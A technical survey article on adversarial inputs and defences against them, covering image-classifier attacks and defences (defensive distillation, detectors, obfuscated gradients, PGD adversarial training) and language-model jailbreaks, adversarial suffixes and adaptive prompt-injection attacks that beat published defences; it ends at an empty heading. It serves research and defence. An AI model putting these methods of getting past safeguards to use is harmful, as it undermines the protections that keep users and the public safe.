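# Defences against known adversarial inputs: blocklisting, adversarial training and certified robustness

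## What adversarial inputs are and how defences against them are measured

An adversarial input is an input designed to make a machine-learning system give a wrong or forbidden output. Examples include a spam email worded to get past a filter and a prompt written to make a chatbot answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Research on image classifiers began to grow rapidly in 2013, and much of the field shifted to language models about a decade later. Defenders have mostly either blocked attacks they have already seen, trained the model on attacks, or proved that no attack exists within some stated limit. New attacks often take little effort to make, so blocking the known ones may never be enough.

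In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted a photograph's pixel values by roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs by what is in them, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018). The two pictures look identical to a person.

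Language models are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, appended strings of text to requests that chatbots normally refused. The same strings made several companies' chatbots comply, though at very different rates. Such a string, often meaningless to people, is called an adversarial suffix. It is one kind of jailbreak, a prompt or technique that makes a language model give output its safeguards should prevent.

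### Why tiny changes add up

A simple image classifier might multiply each pixel value by a weight, add up the results and answer "yes" if the total is above zero. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels and each weight is 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who knows the weights can raise pixel values by 0.01 where the weight is positive and lower them by 0.01 where it is negative. Each change adds 0.001 to the total, so together they add 1. An image that scored −0.5 now scores 0.5, which changes the answer from "no" to "yes".

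In general, if each of n inputs moves by ε and the weights have average size m, the output moves by ε × m × n. No single input changes by more than ε, but the effect on the output grows with n, which is very large for images.

Random noise of the same size has much less effect. If each 0.01 shift went up or down at random, most would cancel and the total would typically move by about 0.03. A classifier can therefore handle grainy photographs well and still fail badly under an attack that is no larger.

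Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The shift was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is visible, but people can still read the digits. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers make them behave almost linearly because near-linear networks are easier to train, so the same sum applies approximately. This explanation is probably incomplete. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that the field has struggled to understand fully why these weaknesses exist.

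### What the attacker may change and what the attacker knows

A defence can be tested only if its designers state which attacks it is meant to withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls this statement the threat model and divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The main way to describe an attacker's capabilities is the perturbation set, which contains the changes that the defender assumes the attacker may make to an input. For images, researchers usually limit the size of the change, as measured by a norm. Pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and δ denotes the list of changes to them.

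- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change in the list. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move every pixel value by up to 8 of its 255 steps.
- The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). It works like a shared budget.

An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small colour pictures, consists of 3,072 numbers. Under an ℓ2 limit of 108/255, an attacker can change one of those numbers by 108/255 or all 3,072 by just under 2/255 each.

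These limits are crude. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can exceed both, even though people would still call it the same picture. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but defend using the limits, arguing that a model that fails against small changes within them will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too.

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, and can compute how much each small change to the input would change the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which sometimes include the model's confidence scores. Evaluators usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public.

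Prompts have no agreed perturbation set. In image classification, the correct answer depends on the input. If someone swaps a picture of a cat for one of a dog, "dog" is the correct answer, so researchers need a limit that keeps the cat a cat, and a small norm does that tolerably well. But a chatbot that must never explain how to make a weapon must not do so for any prompt. Rando and colleagues point out that the behaviour to prevent no longer depends on the input, so there is no original for the attacker to stay close to. The attacker can use role-play, a long conversation or a suffix of gibberish. Researchers can still set a limit, such as twenty appended tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), but attackers have no reason to keep to it.

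The lack of a boundary also makes trivial cases hard to exclude. A prompt that asks the model to repeat a harmful passage contained in the prompt produces harmful text but reveals nothing. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) formally define a jailbreak as any transformation of a harmful request after which the model's answer fulfils the original intent. This is about as tight as the definition gets, and it puts no limit on the transformation.

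### What each defence claims

A blocklist is a list of known bad strings or patterns that a system refuses. It covers only what is on the list and anything else the patterns happen to match.

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks, ideally ones generated against the current model at every step. Its designers hope the model will also resist new attacks, at least those from the perturbation set used in training, but the method does not guarantee this and the only evidence for it comes from tests.

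A certificate is a proof that, for one particular input, no change within the perturbation set alters the model's answer. The proof holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, a guarantee that neither blocklisting nor adversarial training can offer. But it doesn't cover changes outside the set, and it applies only to inputs that somebody has checked. Carlini and colleagues stress that a proof about the images in a test set doesn't extend to new images.

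### Ceilings and floors

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly when nobody is attacking. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the perturbation set. Checking every possible change to an image is computationally infeasible, so evaluators search for one that makes the model misclassify it. If they find one, the model has failed on that image, but if they don't, they count the image as a success even though a stronger search might have found one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the model's true robustness.

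How much this matters depends on how thoroughly the evaluator searches. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, studied the usual search, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the model's error and moves the image back inside the limit if the step took it outside. Against an undefended classifier with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, the median image needed three steps. Some images need thousands, and an evaluator who stops after fifty would record those as robust.

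Certified accuracy errs in the other direction. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) defines it, for a radius r, as the share of test images on which the model's prediction is correct and stays correct for every change shorter than r in the ℓ2 norm. In practice evaluators count the images for which they can prove this. Proof methods are cautious, and a failed proof does not mean that an attack exists, so the count is a lower bound on true robustness. (For some methods, including the one in that paper, the bound holds only with a stated high probability.)

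*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports both bounds for one CIFAR-10 model with 81.1% clean accuracy. The upper bound comes from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

| ℓ2 limit | Certified accuracy (floor) | Robust accuracy (ceiling) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 points |
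| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 points |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 points |

At the widest limit, about 22 in every 100 images had neither a successful attack nor a proof of robustness. A better attack would lower the upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better proof method would raise the lower bound.

### Attack success rate and false positives

For language models, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the output the attacker wants. A stronger attacker could only do better, so this rate should be a lower bound on the model's true vulnerability, but only if the evaluator can recognise a successful attack. That is harder than spotting a wrong label on a picture, because deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes judgement, and evaluators mostly leave that decision to another language model.

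*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how much a measured success rate can depend on how answers are judged. Its researchers sent harmful requests several times unchanged and used no other attack. Counting every answer without a refusal phrase as a success gave a rate of 100%. A language model that graded the same kind of answers for content gave 50%, and an informal reading by people gave about 42%. Even when one judge is used throughout, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues, its error rate can differ from one attack to the next, which makes both the raw numbers and the rankings of attacks unreliable.

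The number of attempts matters just as much, because a success rate means very little without it. An attack that works one time in twenty will succeed at least once on about 64% of requests if it gets twenty independent tries at each.

A low attack success rate does not by itself make a good defence, because a model that refuses every request has a rate of zero. Evaluators therefore also count false positives, the harmless inputs that a defence blocks. A guard classifier is a separate model that reads inputs, outputs or both and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Its false positive rate tends to determine whether it is usable. If one request in 10,000 is an attack and the guard wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, it will block about 100 harmless requests for every attack it could catch. Most guards have an adjustable threshold that trades missed attacks against false positives, so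 it is hard to judge a guard from only one of these rates.

### Static and adaptive tests

A static attack set is a fixed collection of attacks made without regard to the defence being tested. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against that defence. Most disappointments in this field come from reporting results on static attack sets as if they were results on adaptive attacks.

If a blocklist contains all 500 strings from a public jailbreak collection, the attack success rate on that collection is zero, however weak the model behind the list is. An attacker who writes a new string still gets through. The weakness is less obvious in a model trained on the same 500 strings, but it can fail in much the same way because it may have learned little beyond what those strings have in common.

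In gradient masking, an image defence hides the slope that an attack follows without removing the adversarial inputs. Attacks that follow the slope stall, so the model looks more robust than it is. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence, can estimate the slope by querying the model or can follow a different measure of error. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a model only with the attack used to train it, and consider any evaluation without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use.

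The advice did not carry over well to language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One of the 12 is designed to prevent prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. It repeats the user's real request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task. The benchmark's own fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against this defence. The adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time by presenting the malicious task as a step the user's own request required, so repeating the request did not help.

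The gap is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared several defences on one small model and found that the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a second model the gap was only 11.5 points. The adaptive attacks were too expensive to run on every case, so the researchers used 40 vulnerable cases for each model, which makes the direction of the result more reliable than its size. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports a much larger gap. Against GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, with no added defence, fixed templates succeeded 12.2% of the time, while an attacker trained by trial and error against that same model reached 94%.

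Adaptive tests can also be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated. A failed adaptive attack leaves the upper bound on the defence's robustness unchanged, and a more persistent attacker may still lower it.

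## The first defences of image classifiers and how they were broken, 2013–2020

Two papers from 2013 showed how easily an attacker can fool a trained classifier. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) did this by following the gradient, the slope of the model's output with respect to each input value. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, they altered an image of a handwritten 3 until a classifier labelled it a 7, though a person would still clearly see a 3.

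Szegedy and colleagues attacked neural networks that classify images. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe their method as a search for the image x′ that minimises

c × ‖x − x′‖² + loss(x′),

where the loss is small when the network gives the label the attacker wants. Szegedy's team repeated the search with different values of c to find the smallest change that worked.

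Szegedy's team thought adversarial images lay in "blind spots" of the network. If so, better training might remove the blind spots, or a detector might reject images that fell into them. Researchers spent the next few years trying both approaches.

### Defensive distillation

The most promising early attempt came from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It changes only how the network learns. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each label, and then a function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

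pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the labels. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network on the labelled images at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run the training images through it and record the probabilities. A sloppy 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same shape on those probabilities instead of the original labels, at the same temperature.
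4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

An ordinary label trains a network to be certain that the sloppy 7 is a 7. Papernot and colleagues expected the softer labels to make the network's output change more gently around each image. They also showed that, for fixed logits, raising T shrinks the gradient. They expected the network to stay this insensitive after T went back to 1, but acknowledged that this step needed more formal analysis.

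The defence appeared very effective. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the attack success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45%, and on CIFAR-10 it fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on unmodified images dropped by at most 1.37 percentage points. The designers attributed the improvement to smaller gradients, which had shrunk by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

Carlini and Wagner showed that the tiny gradients were an artefact. During training, softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. The average combined size of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When T returns to 1, the logits stay large but are no longer divided, which makes the gradients tiny.

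If the top label's score leads the runner-up's by 5, the runner-up's probability is roughly e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, and an attacker can measure how it responds to small changes in the image. If the lead is 100 times larger, the probability is e⁻⁵⁰⁰, about 10⁻²¹⁷. The usual 32-bit format can't hold positive numbers smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so the defence's apparent strength came from gradient masking.

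Dividing the logits by T before applying softmax was enough to make Szegedy's attack work again. (The one-step attack behind the panda image still failed after the same correction, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.) Their own attack avoids the probabilities altogether. For a target label t, it minimises the squared size of the change plus a constant times

max(largest other logit − zₜ, −κ).

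Once the target leads by κ, a larger lead earns nothing more, and the search concentrates on making the change smaller.

This attack succeeded on every image Carlini and Wagner tried against distilled networks. Distillation raised the average ℓ2 change the attack needed from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They say distillation adds almost no value, which seems slightly harsh for CIFAR-10, but a change of that size is still invisible there. The distillation temperature also made no difference, with a correlation of −0.05 between temperature and the size of the change from T = 1 to T = 100.

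They also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. Adversarial images often transfer, meaning that an image built to fool one network also fools another. Hiding a network's gradients therefore can't stop an attacker who has a similar network to practise on. With κ set to 40, nearly all the images they built against an ordinary network also fooled the distilled one.

### Detectors

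Some defences tried to detect and reject adversarial images rather than classify them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten of them. Three trained a neural network to recognise adversarial images, either from the picture or from the classifier's internal values. Three used principal component analysis, which describes data as a mix of patterns ranked by how much they vary. Two ran statistical tests for unusual images or internal values. The last two blurred the image or randomly switched off parts of the network, on the assumption that this would change the label of an adversarial image more often than that of a normal one.

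One of these detectors relied on the fact that adversarial MNIST digits make more use of the lowest-ranked patterns than natural digits do. Those patterns mostly describe the blank border around each digit, where attacks left faint marks. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no blank border, the difference disappeared.

Some detectors did badly even when the attacker didn't know about them. Two that used neural networks caught at least 98% of adversarial images on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they caught 70% and wrongly rejected 40% of ordinary images.

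An attacker who does know about the detector can fold it into the target. Let D be the detector's score, positive when it raises an alarm. Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as one more label, with the score

(D + 1) × the largest logit of any real label.

If the largest logit is 8 and D is 0.5, the alarm label scores 12 and the combined system outputs it. If D is −0.5, the alarm label scores only 4, so the system outputs the classifier's label. An image that the combined system assigns to the attacker's chosen label has fooled both the classifier and the detector, and an ordinary attack can search for one. Against one of the neural detectors this worked every time, and the average change to the image grew only from 2.05 to 2.31. The detector has a gradient, as the classifier does, and an image has thousands of values to adjust, so the extra condition makes the attack only slightly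 harder.

The detector that randomly switched off parts of the network was the hardest to fool. The combined-label attack did not suit it well, and it still caught 60% of the images. Carlini and Wagner then searched for images that fooled many randomly altered copies of the network at once, which worked 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the change to the image had to be about five times larger but was still invisible. None of the other nine detectors did better on CIFAR-10, and five of the ten added no robustness on any dataset.

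### Three ways to obfuscate a gradient

By 2018, some new defences seemed to withstand strong gradient attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no proofs. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for a form of gradient masking that follows directly from a defence's design.

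Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step with no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces a pixel value of 0.66 with the string 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.67 leaves the string unchanged, so the slope is zero. Athalye and colleagues computed the output with the real encoding but calculated the gradient as if each jump were a smooth ramp. They called this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. If a defence only cleans the image, for example by JPEG compression, the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the cleaning did nothing, because the cleaned image closely resembles the original. This gradient is slightly wrong, but accurate enough for the attack to succeed over many steps.

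Stochastic gradients arise when a defence uses randomness. One defence resized each image by a random amount and added a random border before classifying it, so a change that worked for one draw often failed on the next. Attackers can overcome this randomness by averaging the gradient over many draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation. Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce the defence's accuracy to zero, although the defence's designers had called an attack over a larger set of random choices "computationally impossible". The accuracy was zero even when each adversarial image had to succeed ten times out of ten.

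Gradients vanish or explode when a defence passes the image through a very long chain of computations, because multiplying the slopes of so many stages gives a number too small or too large to use. PixelDefend, for example, redraws each image as a more probable one nearby before classifying it. An attacker can remove the long chain from the calculation for such a defence by searching only among images that the redrawing would leave unchanged. The smooth approximation was enough to break PixelDefend, however.

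| Defence | Type of gradient problem | Accuracy in the designers' own test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations (ImageNet, a large photograph collection) | Shattered | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |

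Athalye and colleagues counted six of the seven as completely broken. They partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with the closest one that a generative model can produce. Their attack succeeded only 45% of the time, partly because the defence did not always find the closest image and so made some of the adversarial images ineffective.

Both defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients used adversarial training. The stronger one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.031, or about 8/255. Adding thermometer encoding to this method seemed to raise robust accuracy to 80%, but the new attack reduced it to 30%, well below the 47% from adversarial training alone. The combined model had trained against an attack that the encoding weakened, so it did not learn to resist stronger attacks.

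The designers' own results suggested that their white-box test had overstated the combined defence's robustness. Adversarial images transferred from another model cut its accuracy to 67%, while a white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker with full access to the model should never do worse than one without it. Athalye and colleagues list similar warning signs, such as random guessing that finds adversarial images where gradient attacks fail, or an attack that falls short of 100% success even with no limit on how much it can change the image.

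### Adaptive tests that were too weak

Researchers responded to the criticism by testing more of their defences with adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The thirteen defences they broke came from that last group. The tools for breaking these defences already existed, but the designers had often reused an attack adapted to a different defence.

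k-Winners Take All was an open bet on gradient masking. In each layer it keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can make the output jump. Its designers assumed that gradient attacks are always stronger than attacks that only query the model, and so left out some of the strongest query attacks. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random shifts at every step, which smoothed out the jumps. Accuracy fell from a claimed 13.1% to 0%, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for a version that also used adversarial training.

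*The Odds are Odd* proposed a detector that adds noise to an image and measures how the logits change. Standard attacks are easy to spot this way. Some make the network abnormally confident, while others stop just past the point where the label flips, so a little noise flips it back. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image with a different label and altered the attack image until its logits matched those of the ordinary image. The paper had reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks, but it caught only 17% of these, and none when they also averaged over the noise.

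A third defence, which combined three networks with heavy randomness, failed for a much simpler reason. It misclassified unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time, and its output for the same image could change between attempts, so an attacker could submit one picture repeatedly until it was misclassified.

### Evaluation rules and AutoAttack

Most of the advice from these reviews is about making a defence easy to test by attacking it. Athalye and colleagues want designers to state a testable claim, such as 90% accuracy within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 against a white-box attacker, and to release the code and trained model. The adaptive attack should come after the design is final, and any later change to the defence requires a new attack. Carlini and Wagner ask for results on harder datasets than MNIST, and for the share of adversarial images a detector catches when it wrongly rejects 1% of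 ordinary images. Tramèr and colleagues add that the quantity an attack maximises must track the attack's success, because otherwise even a perfect search can end at an image that doesn't fool the model.

Testing a defence takes skill and time, and two teams testing the same one may get different results. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, built AutoAttack as a common test. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of the usual gradient search that use different measures of error. FAB searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and Square Attack tries random changes without using gradients, which helps against gradient masking.

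An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. If two attacks each break 40 out of 100 images, and 30 of those images are the same, robust accuracy is 60% under either attack alone and 50% under both.

AutoAttack became the standard test for image classifiers. By 2022, RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had used it to score more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). But AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every defence, so it can't replace an adaptive attack. RobustBench also lists the best known accuracy figure for each model alongside its AutoAttack score.

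### Whether a weak defence still raises the attacker's cost

A defender might reply that few real attackers have the model's parameters or a research team's patience. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines whether defences that fall to white-box attacks could still work against a weaker attacker.

Some defences did make attacks require more computation. Breaking k-Winners Take All took 20,000 gradient calculations at each of 100 steps, or two million per image, compared with 400 for the standard attack that Tramèr and colleagues tried first. But Athalye and colleagues write that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not increase robustness.

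That is right for measuring robustness, but a bit strict for a deployed system. Extra work can deter an attacker who must repeat it for every input, particularly if the defender limits the number of attempts. It does much less against an attacker who needs only one altered image, or who can prepare it on a copy of the model. Secrecy can also help. The designers of one image-transformation defence told Athalye and colleagues that it may be stronger when the attacker lacks full details of the process. But Carlini and Wagner attacked one of the neural detectors without its parameters, by training a similar model on different data, and succeeded 98% of the time.

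Published attacks also make later ones easier. Tramèr and colleagues released code for all of theirs, so others do not have to work out the method again. Meanwhile, the defender has to run the defence on every image. The most thorough version of The Odds are Odd runs the network on thousands of noisy copies of each one, though nearly all the images come from people who aren't attacking anything.

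## Adversarial training becomes a working method, 2014–2020

Both defences in the 2018 review that did not rely on obfuscated gradients used adversarial training. Szegedy's team had tried mixing adversarial images into the training data in 2013, but each image took a slow search to make, which limited their experiments. Goodfellow and colleagues made the idea practical a year later with a much cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

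x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y is its correct label and θ is the network's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and ∇ₓL is the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel value moves up or down by exactly ε, whichever raises the loss. Finding this change takes a single gradient computation, and it would be the most damaging change possible under an ℓ∞ limit of ε if the slope stayed the same throughout the perturbation set.

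### Training on one-step attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to minimise the average of two losses, one on the clean image and one on its FGSM version. They recomputed the attacks throughout training so each one targeted the current weights. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, the error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 90%.

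Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training with one-step attacks to ImageNet. They replaced half the images in each training batch with adversarial versions, then tested the network against both one-step attacks and iterated attacks, which take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

| Attack (limit 16/255) | Accuracy of ordinary network | Accuracy after one-step training |
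|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterated | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The training almost eliminated the damage from one-step attacks but barely reduced the damage from iterated ones. A one-step attack measures the slope of the loss at the original image and assumes that it stays the same out to the edge of the perturbation set. A network can therefore reach a low training loss either by becoming robust across the whole set or by having a loss that curves so sharply near each image that the slope there doesn't lead the attack to damaging perturbations.

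Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that the ImageNet network had developed the misleading slope. A one-step attack gave an error rate of 26.6%. When they used half of the allowed change for a random step before following the gradient, the error rate rose to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so the slope at the original image was a worse guide than a random direction. This was gradient masking again, but here it arose unintentionally during training.

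Kurakin and colleagues found another shortcut, which they called label leaking. Networks trained and tested on FGSM images classified them more accurately than clean images. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the change, and a single step is so predictable that a network can learn to recover the label from the pattern of changes. For example, if attacks on pictures of cats tended to darken a certain group of pixels, the darkening would become evidence of a cat. The effect disappeared when the attack took many steps or did not use the correct label. Kurakin and colleagues' main network did not have this problem because they trained it on attacks aimed at whichever label the network ranked least likely. They chose these attacks because training on them gave some of the best test accuracy among the one-step methods they compared.

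### Borrowing attacks from other networks

One-step training failed because the strength of the training attacks depended on the weights of the network being trained. Tramèr and colleagues therefore generated some of the attacks using other networks, which they had trained normally and then frozen. Their method, ensemble adversarial training, switches at random between attacks on the current network and attacks on the frozen ones. A developer can compute the frozen networks' gradients once, in advance.

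Ensemble training worked well against attackers who had to build their images on a different network. Tramèr and colleagues transferred 20 attacks to each version of one ImageNet classifier. The highest error rate from any attack was 44.4% for the ordinary version, 34.5% after one-step training and 27.0% after ensemble training, compared with about 20% on clean images. The ensemble-trained network came first among 70 submissions in the opening round of a 2017 defence competition.

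Ensemble training did not improve robustness against white-box attackers. Iterated attacks and one-step attacks with a random start succeeded about as often as they had after one-step training.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began by writing down what a robust network should achieve:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

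In the formula, S is the perturbation set and δ is one change from it. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause on one image, given the current weights. E averages this worst-case loss over images and their labels, in practice those in the training data. The outer minimum is over the weights, chosen to make this average as small as possible.

Every attack within S is an attempt to solve the inner problem, and FGSM is a rough one. If the maximum loss for an image is low enough, no change in S can fool the network on that image. Training does not prove that the maximum is this low, because the search may not find it.

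Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterated form of FGSM. (Despite the name, the attack climbs towards a higher loss.) Adversarial training with PGD works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Shift each image to a random point in the perturbation set.
3. Using the current weights, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
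4. Project the result back into the perturbation set. Under an ℓ∞ limit, this means clipping any pixel value that has moved more than ε from its original value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.
7. Move to the next batch and compute new attacks with the updated weights.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. On MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 within a limit of 0.3.

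Mądry and colleagues also checked whether PGD comes close to the true maximum loss. For each of several images, they started the search from 100,000 random points. The searches ended far apart, but the final losses for each image were very similar. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find a much higher loss, though they acknowledged that isolated points with a higher loss could still exist.

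### One step with numbers

In this example, a classifier with two inputs computes the score 3x₁ − 2x₂ and outputs "yes" if the score is positive. When the correct output is "yes", the loss is ln(1 + e^(−score)). The original input is (0.50, 0.60), with a score of 0.30. The value of ε is 0.10 and α is 0.06.

Suppose the random start moves the input to (0.44, 0.62), which lowers the score to 0.08. The gradient of the loss there is about (−1.44, 0.96). PGD uses only the signs, so x₁ falls by 0.06 and x₂ rises by 0.06, giving (0.38, 0.68). But x₁ is now 0.12 below its original value, which exceeds the limit, so the projection moves it back to 0.40. The input becomes (0.40, 0.68) and its score is −0.16, so the classifier wrongly outputs "no".

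Now comes the weight update. At the altered input, the gradient of the loss with respect to the two weights is about (−0.22, −0.37). Subtracting it in full changes the weights from 3 and −2 to about 3.22 and −1.63. The altered input now scores 0.18, so the answer is "yes" again. (Real training subtracts only a small fraction of the gradient each time.)

This classifier is linear, so the attack would move in the same direction at every step. In a neural network, the signs of the gradient can change after each small move, so PGD recomputes the gradient at each step.

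### Why the attacks must be fresh

The weight update treats the altered image as fixed, although the most damaging change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and δ is the most damaging change for the current weights. Lowering the loss at x + δ then also lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly in a neural network, but Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial images fall steadily during training.

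The justification no longer holds if the attacks come from an earlier version of the network or from a different one, because each weight update can change which δ is worst. Training on a stored set of attacks lowers the loss at those points but does not search for the new weak points that updates create.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 86.0% on images made by running seven-step PGD against an ordinarily trained copy, but fell to 50.0% when the same attack was run against the network itself. The network would therefore learn almost nothing from further training on attacks precomputed on the copy, though it still misclassifies half the images when attacked directly.

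### How the results held up

Mądry and colleagues reported these accuracies for their adversarially trained networks:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ limit | Clean images | FGSM | Strongest white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.8% | 95.6% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training with PGD required large networks. Small networks trained this way assigned every image to the same class, even though they were accurate after ordinary training. A decision boundary that keeps a whole box around each image on the correct side has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images themselves. This may be why Kurakin and colleagues gained nothing from training on iterated attacks in 2016. They suspected at the time that they needed much larger networks.

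Mądry's group then invited other researchers to break the networks. According to the project pages *mnist challenge* and *cifar10 challenge*, the group first kept the weights secret, then released them in late 2017 and set up leaderboards for white-box attacks. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) attacked the released CIFAR-10 network again. Its accuracy stayed between 45.3% and 46.5% when they used up to 100 steps, a different measure of error or ten random starts. By comparison, attacks had reduced the accuracy of most defences in the 2018 review to zero or close to it.

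*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reported that nobody had broken the larger PGD-trained networks in the public challenges. It also cited a review of recent defences in which only methods that used additional unlabelled data improved on standard PGD training under an ℓ∞ limit.

The MNIST result is less impressive than it looks because nearly every pixel is close to black or white, so rounding each one to 0 or 1 removes most changes smaller than 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues found that this rounding gives similar robustness without adversarial training. No similar trick works on CIFAR-10, where the network still failed on more than half the images. PGD training also needs enough search steps. *FreeLB* (2019) cites work by Qin and colleagues showing that training with too few steps leaves a bumpy loss surface, which stronger attacks can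 exploit.

### Making it cheaper

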